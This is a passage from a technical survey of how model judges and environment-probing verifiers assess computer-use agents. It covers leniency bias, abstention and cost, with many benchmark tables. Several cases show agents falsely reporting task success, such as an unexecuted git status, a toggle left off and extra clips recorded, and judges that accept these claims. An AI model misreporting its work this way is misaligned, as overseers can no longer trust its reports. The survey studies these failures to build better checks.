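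As the number of real screenshots grew, F1 fell from 68 to 61. Precision dropped from 56% to 45% while recall rose slightly, so the judge was passing more failed attempts. When the added images were noise, F1 stayed level up to eight images and then rose. Input length therefore can't explain the decline, and competing content is the more likely cause. The experiment tested only one small judge, and a larger model might do better.

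More screenshots improved agreement in WebVoyager, but He and colleagues started with the last screenshot alone, so each addition could supply missing evidence. In the padding experiment, the judge had the decisive evidence from the start, and further screenshots could do little except distract it. A judge needs access to the whole trajectory, but may do better if it doesn't have to look at all of it at once.

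SeekJudge divides the work among four agents, all of which run on the same model:

1. The Condense agent compares the screenshots before and after each action and describes in a few lines what changed.
2. The Ground agent works out what each action hit. It might turn "click 128, 453" into a click on the Save button.
3. The Seek agent reads the resulting text timeline. If it needs more evidence, it picks a screenshot and writes a question about it, such as what total a certain cell shows.
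4. The Analyze agent sees only that question and that screenshot, and answers in text. The Seek agent can then ask again, for up to eight rounds.

No agent looks at more than two images at a time. At the end, the Seek agent classifies every step and gives the trajectory seven scores from 0 to 100, including how much of the task is complete, how reliable the evidence for success is, and how reliable the evidence for failure is. A small statistical model combines the seven scores into one, which a fixed threshold converts to PASS or FAIL.

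Wan and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributes. They used two strong models here, DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the Seek agent and Gemini 3.0 Flash for the Analyze agent. Trajectory F1 measures how well the system judges whole trajectories, and step F1 measures how well it finds the judged agent's mistaken steps.

| Parts in use | Trajectory F1 | Step F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Condense, Ground and the question loop | 74.9 | 45.7 |
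| Condense and Ground | 72.6 | 38.7 |
| Condense only | 72.3 | 40.1 |
| Ground only | 67.1 | 34.3 |

Most of the judge's performance comes from the written timeline. Without the question loop, the judge decides from text alone, much like the description-based judge of 2024, and still comes within 2.3 points of the full system. On 278 trajectories, a gap that small could be partly chance. The loop helps more with finding mistaken steps, while the Ground agent adds almost nothing once the Condense agent is there. Relying on text is also risky because, if the timeline omits a detail, the Seek agent may have no reason to open the screenshot that shows it.

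Text takes up much less of a model's context window than images do. For a trajectory with 52 images, SeekJudge's largest request was about 12,000 tokens (the units in which a model processes its input), compared with 80,000 for CUAJudge. Extrapolating from these measurements, Wan and colleagues expect CUAJudge to fill a 128,000-token window at about 90 images and SeekJudge at about 700. Some attempts already run to hundreds of steps, such as the 493-step expense claim in OSWorld 2.0.

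Wan and colleagues wanted a judge small enough to supply rewards during reinforcement learning, so they trained a model with nine billion parameters to fill all four roles. They trained it on recordings of larger models filling those roles on 10,905 tasks. On AgentRewardBench, it had a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 79.2%. WebJudge with o4-mini had a higher precision, 82.0%, but a recall of only 47.8%.

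SeekJudge's precision fell to 68.6% on Wan and colleagues' own benchmark, for which they kept cases that a version with larger models had been unsure about. Nearly a third of its passes were wrong, compared with about a fifth for a human expert who judged the same trajectories without seeing the labels. The statistical model that combines the seven scores was fitted using labels from both benchmarks, but scoring each trajectory with a version fitted without that trajectory's label changed F1 by less than two points.

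## How accurate model judges are, and why they pass too much

Designers have mostly tested their judges on attempts they picked themselves, so the published figures are hard to compare. In *OSReward* (July 2026), Sun and colleagues tested 27 general-purpose models as judges on the same attempts, with the same prompt. The best judged about nine in ten attempts correctly but did much worse on failures that look like successes.

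### Twenty-seven judges on the same attempts

Sun and colleagues collected new attempts because the benchmark labels on existing ones may be wrong. Annotators wrote about 1,500 instructions for websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows, and about 800 remained after their colleagues checked them. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then attempted these tasks, taking up to 100 steps per attempt. An automatic filter removed attempts spoiled by crashes or bot detection.

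Three people independently labelled each of the remaining 1,128 attempts and wrote down their reasons. They were unanimous on 75%. Two senior reviewers reviewed the other 282 together and discarded 109 attempts rather than force a label. That left 1,019 attempts, with 440 successes and 579 failures. If all the discarded attempts were disputed, a single annotator's first label matched the final one on roughly 89% to 94% of the 1,019.

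Each judge received the last five screenshots and the text of every thought and action, and gave its verdict without using any tools. The results for seven of them, with recall converted to error rates, were:

| Judge | Accuracy (all) | FPR (all) | FNR (all) | Accuracy (hard) | FPR (hard) | FNR (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 69.7% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
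| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 12.2% | 8.2% | 67.3% | 32.3% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 19.7% | 2.5% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 20.2% | 3.4% | 57.0% | 55.6% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 7.8% | 27.0% | 63.0% | 22.7% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 31.0% | 3.2% | 39.4% | 82.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 53.7% | 0.2% | 31.1% | 98.5% | 1.2% |

The best judges are therefore about as accurate as a single careful annotator at the lower end of that range. Their ranking means little because chance alone could move any of these accuracies by about two points.

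The hard set consists of 284 attempts, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. Reviewers checked them again and deliberately raised the share of failures to 70%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7% on this set, the same as a judge that always answers FAIL would. Opus 4.8 recognised about 70% of the successes and 70% of the failures, which gives it a Youden's J of about 0.4, compared with 0 for always answering FAIL. The average judge was right on 52% of the hard set.

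The errors are also concentrated in the hard set, which accounts for 86 of Opus 4.8's roughly 105 mistakes. It judged about 97% of the other 735 attempts correctly. Its accuracy elsewhere would depend mainly on how many of an agent's attempts are as deceptive as those in the hard set. On that set, judges did worst on Windows and best on mobile. They caught planning mistakes, which tend to show in the agent's text, more often than misread screens or misplaced clicks.

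### Wrong passes outnumber wrong fails

Across all 27 judges, wrong passes outnumbered wrong fails three to one. Even among the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. In two thirds of all errors, the agent stopped short of the goal and the judge passed it anyway. Sun and colleagues call this tendency a leniency bias.

Part of the imbalance comes from the test set, which has 1.3 failures for every success, so there are more chances for a wrong pass. Some judges wrongly failed more attempts than they wrongly passed. GPT-5.2's error rates work out to about 45 wrong passes and 119 wrong fails, which contradicts Sun and colleagues' statement that passing unfinished work was every judge's leading error and made up at least 48% of its mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini also had slightly more wrong fails than wrong passes. The Universal Verifier runs on GPT-5.2, so some of its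 strictness may come from the model rather than the design.

In 88% of the disagreements between eight of the judges and OSWorld's official scripts, the judge passed an attempt that the script failed. Sun and colleagues count all of these as false positives, but some must be correct passes, because about a fifth of the scripts' FAIL verdicts on one strong agent were wrong. Wan and colleagues checked similar disagreements on another benchmark, where a judge built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, disagreed with the verdict from the benchmark's rules on 71 of about 1,000 attempts. A human reviewer who didn't know which verdict came from the judge sided with it on 48 of the 71.

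*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) had already found model judges more lenient than the benchmarks' official rules. Experts labeled 1,302 attempts by four web agents on five benchmarks. Measured against those labels, the official rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. The most precise of 12 model judges, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%.

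Suppose 100 attempts succeed, taking the experts' labels as correct. At those rates, the rules pass 56 of them and about 11 failures. That total of 67 understates the number of successes by a third. The GPT-4o judge passes 83 of the successes and about 36 failures. Its total of 119 overstates the number of successes by about a fifth, and about three in ten of its passes are wrong.

### Does the agent's own account persuade the judge?

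To find out what judges rely on, Sun and colleagues reran 12 of them with parts of the input removed or changed. They also reran a smaller group on unchanged input, with some randomness in the model's output, to see how much verdicts vary by chance.

| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts and actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove only the thoughts | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
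| Change the choice of screenshots or remove the click marker | less than half a point | 5–7% |
| Rerun the same input with random sampling | almost none | 6–9% |

They conclude that the agent's text drives the verdict and that this explains the leniency, because a judge that trusts the agent's account will accept a confident false claim of success. In one of their cases, the agent had to run `git status`. The command never appears in the terminal, but several judges concluded from the agent's account that the task was done.

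The experiment supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. The agent gives its account of the task mostly in its thoughts, and removing them changed 11.6% of verdicts, not far above the 6% to 9% that change by chance. Accuracy also fell slightly, but it should have risen if false claims were the judges' main problem.

Most of the 7.2-point drop therefore seems to come from hiding the actions, which record what the agent tried to do. The drop was several times larger on web tasks, where the agent submits its final answer as an action. The judging prompt requires a FAIL when an answer is missing, so hiding the actions probably caused many of the wrong verdicts there.

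The comparison with screenshots is also uneven, because one condition removed all of the text, but every condition kept at least one screenshot. The small effect of changing the screenshots shows that a judge can do without some of them, but not that it ignores them.

Still, the experiment doesn't rule out persuasion, because when only the thoughts are removed, the input still contains a final answer that claims success. Changing only that claim would be a more direct test.

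Lù and colleagues went further and removed every view of the final page from a judge running on GPT-4o mini. With only the agent's reasoning and actions, the judge had a precision of 60.7% and a recall of 73.9%, compared with 64.5% and 78.3% when it also saw the last screenshot. That judge based most of its verdicts on text the agent had written, although a small model from 2024 may rely on text more than current ones do.

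Judges can also be too generous when nobody is making a claim. Shi and colleagues gave their judge a financial memo that they knew to be perfect, but their software extracted only the memo's text and tables and left out the charts. The judge marked the chart items as correct even though it wrote that it "cannot verify specific data from rendered text". It gave the memo only 0.5 overall, so missing input can make a judge too harsh as well as too generous. Once a vision model read the charts, the score rose to 0.98. The new setup also caught a mistake in another model's memo, where a bar showed a gain instead of a loss.

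Some wrong passes happen because the judge misses details on the screen or lacks relevant knowledge. *CUARewardBench* (2025), from Tencent's Youtu-Agent team, tests judges on 272 human-labelled OSWorld attempts and examines 53 errors by its best single judge, GLM-4.5V. Faulty reasoning accounted for 36% of these errors and misread screens for 30%. In one case, the agent struck through a line of text but left out the last few characters, and the judge failed to detect this. In another, the user wanted larger text and the agent magnified the whole screen. The judge passed the attempt because it lacked the knowledge that Ubuntu has a separate setting for text size.

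The prompt also affects which errors a judge makes. *CUARewardBench* ran GLM-4.5V with two prompts. With the first, the model describes the screenshots and then decides whether the task succeeded. With the second, it also looks for redundant steps, the first error and a better action. The second prompt lowered the FPR from 29% to 17% but raised the FNR from 7% to 23%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Sun and colleagues suggest that telling judges to verify completion might reduce leniency, but going by this result, judges would probably also fail more successful runs.

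A common cause may be that judges tend to pass an attempt when they see nothing wrong with it. The agent's account may have hidden the problem, or the judge may never have received evidence of it. Sun and colleagues found signs of missing evidence on OSWorld, where the measured false positive rate rose from 20% to 37% for attempts longer than 16 steps. They attribute the rise to the last five screenshots no longer being enough to confirm the result.

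### More thinking, repeated runs and votes

Longer reasoning helps weak judges most. In *OSReward*, turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 2.8 points. Claude Opus 4.6, which already reasoned at length, gained only 0.4 points from its maximum setting. GPT-5.5 rose from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at the highest, slightly above the best score in the main comparison.

When a judge using random sampling was run again on the same attempts, 6% to 9% of its verdicts changed, though its overall accuracy stayed about the same. These changes average out in a benchmark score, but not in reinforcement learning, where each verdict is a separate reward. Shi and colleagues gave their judge three identical copies of one output and got scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. If three identical attempts in a GRPO group received those scores, training would favour one over the others even though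 they were the same.

A majority vote can cancel out random errors, but not errors that the judges share. The top judges in *OSReward* agreed with one another (kappa of about 0.71) and tended to misjudge the same attempts. Judges from different companies agreed almost as often as judges from the same one. A vote among the top three was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge and cost several times as much.

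Sun and colleagues also report that for 99% of the attempts, at least one judge in the pool was right, and they see this as a sign that better ways of combining judges could help. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a pool with one judge that passes every attempt and one that fails every attempt would reach 100%, and the real pool has some very lenient judges and some strict ones.

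Voting works better if it gives no verdict when the judges disagree. *CUARewardBench* combines three judges, made from two models and two prompts, and accepts a verdict only if all three agree. Of the accepted verdicts, 89.8% of the PASS verdicts and 93.3% of the FAIL verdicts were correct. The best single judge, with the strict prompt, was correct on 82.9% of its PASS verdicts and 77.6% of its FAIL verdicts.

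The reported rates imply that the three judges agreed on about 178 of the 272 attempts, so the method left about a third without a verdict. These missing verdicts matter less for filtering training data than for a benchmark, which needs a result for every attempt. But the discarded attempts may be the most useful for training, and *CUARewardBench* includes no training runs to test this.

### What a reliable verdict costs

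At list prices in May 2026, judging all 1,019 attempts once cost about $86 with Claude Opus 4.8, or 8.4 cents per verdict, and $45 with GPT-5.5. Sun and colleagues give the example of a modest reinforcement-learning run with 200 updates, each using 16 tasks and 16 attempts per task. The 51,200 verdicts it requires would cost about $4,000 with Opus 4.8 and $2,300 with GPT-5.5. A large company could easily afford this, but an academic group that needs many such runs might not.

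They therefore trained a cheaper judge, OS-Shepherd, in versions with 9 billion and 35 billion parameters:

1. They collected about 320,000 verdicts from strong judges on new and existing attempts. None of the attempts came from the test set.
2. They kept an attempt only if its judges were nearly unanimous. This replaced human labelling and left about 97,000 training examples from 70,000 attempts.
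3. They trained the open model Qwen3.5 to reproduce a strong judge's verdict together with its reasoning.
4. They then used GRPO on about 3,100 attempts, mostly failures that look like successes. They chose cases that the model got wrong by default but sometimes got right when sampled repeatedly, so that there were correct answers to reward.

The training made the 9-billion-parameter model much stricter. Its false positive rate on the full set fell from 40% to 14%, while its false negative rate rose from 1% to 13%. The larger version did about equally well.

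| Judge | Cost for 1,019 verdicts | Accuracy (all) | Accuracy (hard) | Balanced accuracy (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $86.04 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | $45.44 | 89.5% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | $2.17 | 86.1% | 56.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $2.02 | 87.0% | 57.0% | 65.2% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.36 | 86.1% | 60.2% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | $1.36 | 76.7% | 39.4% | 55.9% |

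OS-Shepherd-9B is more accurate on the hard set than every similarly priced judge, a result Sun and colleagues emphasise, but accuracy favours strict judges there because 70% of the attempts are failures. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini have slightly higher balanced accuracy. OS-Shepherd's advantage over them is a lower FPR, 42% on the hard set compared with 56% for Gemini 3 Flash. That may be useful in a reward, but OS-Shepherd isn't clearly better at telling success from failure. It is also open, so a laboratory can run it on its own hardware without a company's updates changing its behaviour.

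OS-Shepherd-9B was also strict on attempts from OSWorld and AndroidWorld, where it caught far more failures than untrained Qwen models did. On the harder attempts that Wan and colleagues collected, it had a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 63.4%. Their SeekJudge-9B was more lenient, with a precision of 68.6% and a recall of 80.8%.

### Judging side effects and single steps

In *OSReward*, people also graded the successful attempts on whether the agent had kept to what the user wanted. GPT-5.5 matched these grades best, but its balanced accuracy was only 58.7%. Giving every attempt the same grade would score 50%. Judges mostly gave the top grade regardless of what had happened. In *AgentRewardBench*, by contrast, the GPT-4o mini judge reported side effects too often, and only about 7% of those reports were correct.

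Finding the step where an attempt went wrong is even harder than judging the outcome. In CUAStepBench, Wan and colleagues' benchmark of deliberately hard cases, people also labeled all 5,634 steps of the attempts and marked about 500 as mistakes.

The best step judge tested, SeekJudge running on larger models, found 43% of the mistaken steps, while SeekJudge-9B found 33%. Fewer than half of the steps the best judge flagged were mistakes, so if training penalised every flagged step, the agent would often lose reward for a correct action.

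*CUARewardBench* has labels for 346 steps, chosen because they were decisive. The wrong steps had to look reasonable, and judges often accepted them. GLM-4.5V accepted 55% of them with the more lenient of two prompts, which shows the judge only what happened up to the step, so it can't see the consequences. Requiring three judges to agree made their verdicts more reliable, but they agreed on fewer than half of the steps.

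*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that NVIDIA released in September, splits each of 305 tasks into subgoals, 9.2 on average, that the agent has to complete in order. For every step, the judge labels which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. Human annotators answered the same questions and needed 5 to 20 hours per task.

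The judge reads the whole attempt in one request, which can contain hundreds of screenshots. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests of that size. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers. Wang and colleagues count each question after the first only if the judge answered the previous one correctly.

| Question about the step | GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | Second human |
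|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 94.5 | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 67.5 | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 69.5 | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 67.8 | 94.3 | 97.6 |

Reasoning helped much more with recognising completion than it did in *OSReward*, but the results are consistent when gains are measured from the same starting point. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 83.8% of whole subgoals correctly without reasoning, 92.9% at medium effort and 94.1% at maximum effort. GPT-5.5 gained similarly little above medium effort. A judge needs some reasoning to keep track of a long attempt, but further reasoning adds little.

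More reasoning made the judge worse at assessing feasibility. People judged the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of cases, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% with maximum reasoning. Wang and colleagues point out that feasibility is partly subjective, since a menu option that seems not to exist may be in a submenu that nobody has opened. Still, two people agreed on feasibility far more often than the judge agreed with people.

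Judging all 305 attempts this way cost about $250 with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, or 82 cents per attempt. The much smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cost $15 and judged 91.2% of the subgoals correctly, a few percentage points below Sol.

Those points matter because an agent completes an *OSWorld-Pro* task only if it completes every feasible subgoal. If errors were independent, a judge that is right on 94.1% of subgoals would get all nine or so right in about 57% of tasks. Real errors probably cluster in the same tasks, which would make that share higher. Even so, the benchmark's five best agents score between 74.8% and 77.7%, too close together for this judge to rank them reliably. One of the five, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also the judge for all of them. Wang and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that its own score was the lowest of the five, but without human verdicts on the same attempts, nobody can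 tell whether that score should have been even lower.

Researchers are already using step judgements as rewards. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (October 2026) tests its step judge on CUARewardBench and CUAStepBench, and uses the judge's scores to adjust GRPO advantages when training UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

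## Verifiers that inspect the environment after the attempt

When an agent edits a document or changes a setting, the last screenshot may show a change that the agent never saved. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on single interface elements, therefore counts only committed changes, and some of its tasks fail unless the agent presses Apply, Save, OK or Confirm. If the recording shows neither a save nor an unsaved-changes marker, a model judge cannot tell whether the agent saved the file, but a verifier that inspects the environment can open the file and check.

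*Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples where screenshots were not enough to judge an attempt. In the media player VLC, a screenshot showed the requested interface mode but not whether VLC had saved it, so the paper's verifier read the configuration file. In a spreadsheet task, the agent had correctly updated the file from the command line, but the open window still showed the old values, so a judge that saw only screenshots failed the attempt.

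The verifier needs an environment that still exists when the attempt ends. It can click through menus using only the agent's session, but it needs a command line to read files and usually needs administrator rights to read a phone app's database. Researchers have those rights on an emulator, but users rarely have them on their own phones. To check a request such as "take one photo", the verifier also needs a record of which photos existed beforehand. A programmatic checker needs much the same access, but its author writes the test in advance, while a probing verifier can choose its next check after seeing the result of the last one.

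### ProRe sends a second agent to look

*ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits verification between two models. A reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the original task and writes a short follow-up task to check the result. If the original task was to create a contact for Hugo Pereira, the follow-up task is to find the phone number stored for him. An acting model, usually the small phone agent V-Droid, carries out the follow-up task in the live environment. It then condenses the original trajectory and its own findings into two sets of short claims, and the reasoning model decides whether the two sets agree.

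This approach relies on inspecting the environment being easier than doing the task. On AndroidWorld, V-Droid completed 53.6% of the original tasks, taking 14.7 steps on average. The inspection tasks took it 6.2 steps on average, but it still completed only 66.7% of them.

ProRe averaged 93.7% accuracy across attempts by three agents, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that only read trajectories. The gap in average F1 was much larger, 83.0 compared with 63.6, but about four fifths of it came from one agent that succeeded in only 7.9% of its attempts, or about nine successes on a benchmark of AndroidWorld's size.

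Dai and colleagues also added the parts of ProRe one at a time. The errors below are shares of all attempts:

| Version | Accuracy | Wrong passes | Wrong fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probing | 88.8% | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| Probing with a generic question | 89.5% | 2.6% | 7.9% |
| Errands written by the reasoning model | 91.4% | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| Comparison of claims added | 93.1% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Repeated probing added | 94.8% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

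Basic probing mostly replaced wrong passes with wrong fails, likely because when the acting model looks in the wrong album and reports no photo, the reasoning model concludes that the agent never took one. When Shi, Wu and colleagues let an open model, Qwen3.6, check results only by clicking through the interface, its precision similarly rose but its recall dropped sharply. A verifier prompt in *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on computer-use safety, includes a warning against this mistake: "Absence of proof that the agent acted is NOT proof of failure."

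Probing with a poor acting model can make a verifier less accurate than not probing. Dai and colleagues tested ProRe with five acting models, and its accuracy ranged from 85.7% to 93.1%. With three of the five, accuracy was below the 88.8% that ProRe reached without probing.

### VAGEN reads the recording first

Cui and colleagues object that ProRe's reasoning model writes its errands without seeing the trajectory, and that ProRe probes even when the recording would have settled the matter. Their own verifier, VAGEN, is a single agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It starts with the cheapest evidence and stops as soon as it has enough:

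1. It reads the final screenshot and a summary of what the agent saw and did. The summary leaves out the agent's plans, which may contain mistakes.
2. If the result is unclear, it opens earlier screenshots of its choice.
3. If it is still unclear, it runs shell commands or Python code, or operates the interface.

In one OSWorld task, the agent had to turn on Ubuntu's Do Not Disturb mode. It opened the right menu and clicked, but the menu closed and the next screenshot showed only the desktop. The agent still reported success. VAGEN looked through the screenshots, found nothing decisive and opened the menu itself. The switch was still off, so VAGEN returned FAIL.

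Cui and colleagues compared VAGEN with other verifiers on OSWorld-Verified, using the labels they had corrected by hand. All the verifiers ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The FPR column is calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Verifier | Accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts | FPR | FNR | Accuracy, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with all actions and the last 15 screenshots | 84.7% | 24% | 10.5% | 85.3% |
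| ProRe | 87.3% | 19% | 9.2% | 88.4% |
| VAGEN | 92.9% | 11% | 4.8% | 93.4% |

VAGEN made fewer errors of both kinds than ProRe and needed about half as many screenshots. The gap was smaller on AndroidWorld. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts, VAGEN was 93.1% accurate and ProRe 91.4%, a difference of two attempts out of 116.

Most of the benefit of probing the environment came from operating the interface. Measured against the official scripts, VAGEN's accuracy was 83.1% with all its tools and 78.5% without any that interact with the environment. Removing only the ability to click and type lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, while removing only the shell and Python tools lowered it by 1.1.

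VAGEN also depends on a strong model. A second paper titled *VeriCUA*, *Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards* (2026) by Zhizhou Wang, Yaxi Lu and colleagues, tested VAGEN with a four-billion-parameter model. On OSWorld, VAGEN agreed with the official checker on 65.3% of attempts, while a judge that voted over screenshots agreed on 71.5% with the same model.

### VeriCUA step by step

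The *VeriCUA* that earlier sections discussed is by Sun and colleagues at Google and the University of Hong Kong. It is stricter than ProRe and VAGEN about what counts as evidence, and it may decline to give a verdict. With access to the environment, it works as follows:

1. **Inspect the context.** A model finds out which applications, folders and databases exist, and how the databases are organised.
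2. **Write the requirements.** A hard requirement must hold for the attempt to pass, while a soft one is an additional check. For a request to save a note, the text and the fact that it is saved are hard requirements. The folder where the application keeps its notes is only a place to look.
3. **Choose checks.** For each hard requirement, the model writes two checks that look in different places where possible. A check consists of permitted read commands and a test of their output, either a line of code or a question for a model.
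4. **Label the evidence.** The surrounding software, not the model, records where each observation came from. A file read or a database query is "attested" evidence, while the agent's message that it has finished is only "asserted". The software also separates persistent evidence, such as a stored file, from volatile evidence, such as the current screen.
5. **Combine the findings by fixed rules.** One attested, persistent confirmation marks a requirement as met. Marking it as unmet takes two refutations from separate checks. Anything else leaves it unknown.
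6. **Decide or abstain.** If all hard requirements are met, the verdict is PASS. If any is unmet, it is FAIL. Otherwise VeriCUA abstains.

An agent's claim can suggest where a verifier should look, but it can never satisfy a requirement. In one AndroidWorld task, the user wanted one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. A model judge and a generated checker both passed the attempt. VeriCUA queried the phone's media database, counted the clips and returned FAIL. Sun and colleagues report that VeriCUA rejected about 80% of false completion claims across three benchmarks.

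*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) applies the same distinction to the verifier's own claims. Its system, Sauron, judges personal-assistant agents that work through software tools instead of a graphical interface. One model investigates and proposes claims, and a separate step checks each claim against the source it cites. If the model claims that an account lookup returned $200 and the record shows $250, Sauron discards the claim.

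### The comparison on three benchmarks

Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA on AndroidWorld, OSWorld and ScienceBoard, a benchmark of tasks in scientific desktop software. All three verifiers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and abstentions count as FAIL:

| Benchmark | Verifier | Precision | Recall | FPR | Accuracy | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Model judge | 79.3% | 69.7% | 15.4% | 78.4% | 100% |
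| AndroidWorld | Generated checker | 77.8% | 84.8% | 16.9% | 82.4% | 100% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 90.6% | 87.9% | 7.7% | 90.5% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Model judge | 68.2% | 75.0% | 27.9% | 73.4% | 100% |
| OSWorld | Generated checker | 70.6% | 78.1% | 25.9% | 75.9% | 100% |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 80.3% | 71.3% | 13.9% | 79.5% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | Model judge | 42.9% | 60.0% | 24.8% | 71.6% | 100% |
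| ScienceBoard | Generated checker | 50.9% | 72.5% | 21.7% | 76.9% | 100% |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 77.4% | 60.0% | 5.4% | 86.4% | 70% |

VeriCUA has the lowest false positive rate (FPR) on every benchmark, and on OSWorld its rate is about half that of the other two verifiers. On ScienceBoard it wrongly passed 7 of 129 failures, while the generated checker passed 28, often because its script looked for the result in the wrong place. The generated checker's AndroidWorld figures are slightly inconsistent. Its reported FPR is 16.9%, but its precision and recall imply 8 wrong passes among 41 failures, or 19.5%. The higher rate would make VeriCUA's lead slightly larger.

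The competing verifiers were fairly weak, however. The model judge saw only the instruction and the final screenshot, which is much less than judges from 2025 and 2026 usually get. The generated checker was a script that ran once, without the trial runs and repairs that *CUA-Gym* and *OpenComputer* use.

On AndroidWorld, letting VeriCUA use code to read stored data, in addition to observing the interface, raised the share of attempts it decided from 45% to 82% and its recall from 57.6% to 87.9%, while wrong passes stayed at three. VAGEN gained little from code, perhaps because it can open a menu to find a hidden setting. VeriCUA can only capture what is already on the screen, so it has to find hidden settings by reading files and databases.

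### What abstaining does to the numbers

On OSWorld, VeriCUA decided 78% of the 361 attempts, and 88.7% of those decisions matched the official checker. Together with the figures in the table, this implies roughly the following counts:

| | PASS | FAIL | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly successful | 114 | 4 | 42 | 160 |
| Truly failed | 28 | 136 | 37 | 201 |

Precision is 114 of 142 (80.3%) whether or not abstentions count as FAIL, because none of them is a PASS. Recall is 114 of 118 (97%) among decided attempts. If abstentions count as FAIL, it falls to 114 of 160 (71.3%), because the 42 successes on which VeriCUA abstained become misses. The FPR improves from 28 of 164 (17%) to 28 of 201 (13.9%), because the 37 undecided failures count as correct rejections.

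Part of VeriCUA's low FPR on OSWorld therefore comes from the scoring convention. Even 17% would be well below the other two verifiers' rates, but VeriCUA probably abstains on harder attempts, so a fair comparison would score all three verifiers on the same 282 attempts. VeriCUA's lead is narrower on Youden's J, where it scores 0.57, compared with 0.52 for the generated checker and 0.47 for the model judge.

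VeriCUA abstained on nearly all the successes it missed, and wrongly judged only about four to be failures. A benchmark that counted the abstentions as failures would report a success rate of 39% for this agent instead of 44%.

Other designs avoid unresolved verdicts. Sauron marks any requirement it can't resolve as unmet. Zhizhou Wang and colleagues trained their verifier with a reward of −1.0 for an unresolved verdict, lower than the reward for a wrong one, which teaches it to reach a decision.

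### Whose label is right

The reference labels in this comparison came from the official checkers, which wrongly fail many attempts on OSWorld. Sun and colleagues estimate that VeriCUA was right to pass about 18 of the 28 OSWorld attempts counted as its false positives. If so, its precision on OSWorld was about 93% instead of 80%. The other two verifiers' scores would presumably improve too, since they probably passed some of the same attempts.

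Cui and colleagues reported that VAGEN's accuracy on Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts was 83.1% when measured against the scripts and 92.9% against the corrected labels.

### Looking can change the result

If a verifier presses Ctrl+S while checking whether the agent saved a document, it destroys the evidence. Shi, Wu and colleagues ran the official script after each verifier finished, to compare each verdict with the state that the verifier left behind. On the same 321 recordings, the scripts counted 171 successes after the screenshot-only judges, but 152 to 164 after the three versions of the interactive verifier. Differences between replays could explain some of the gap, but the interactive verifier's actions probably turned some successes into failures.

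VeriCUA has the strongest protection against changing the environment during the check. It accepts only listed read commands and compares the relevant stored data before and after the check. VAGEN needs to click, so in its read-only mode it relies on a prompt and a second model to prevent harmful actions. ProRe tells its reasoning model to ignore any changes the acting model made, but this doesn't undo them.

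A stored snapshot of the machine would let a verifier check the same final state several times. Sun and colleagues restore one in about 15 seconds on AndroidWorld, while Cui and colleagues consider snapshots too slow and bulky for repeated checks on OSWorld. Replaying the agent's actions to recreate the state takes fewer resources, but may not bring back unsaved edits and open dialogs. Zhizhou Wang and colleagues therefore tested only on attempts that had the same outcome in six replays, which excludes less predictable attempts.

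### What leaves no trace

Some requirements concern what happened during the attempt. If an agent must consult a bank account before reporting a total, its report can contain the right number even if it never looked at the account. Sanayei and colleagues had people label 411 such process requirements. Sauron, which reads both the final state and the record of the agent's actions, reached an F1 of 0.97 at finding unmet requirements. The best verifier that read only the final state reached 0.90. Inspecting the environment can therefore supplement the record of the agent's actions but not replace it.

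On live websites, the verifier usually can't query the company's database. It may be able to confirm a purchase by opening the order page through the user's account, but it then relies on what the page displays. When only a recording is available, VeriCUA examines the screenshots and logs, and its advantage over other judges can shrink. On recorded WebArena attempts, it was 82.7% accurate, compared with 81.3% for the best competing judge. In 23% of cases, the recording didn't contain enough evidence to decide, and VeriCUA used a single-call judge's verdict instead of abstaining.

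### Time and cost

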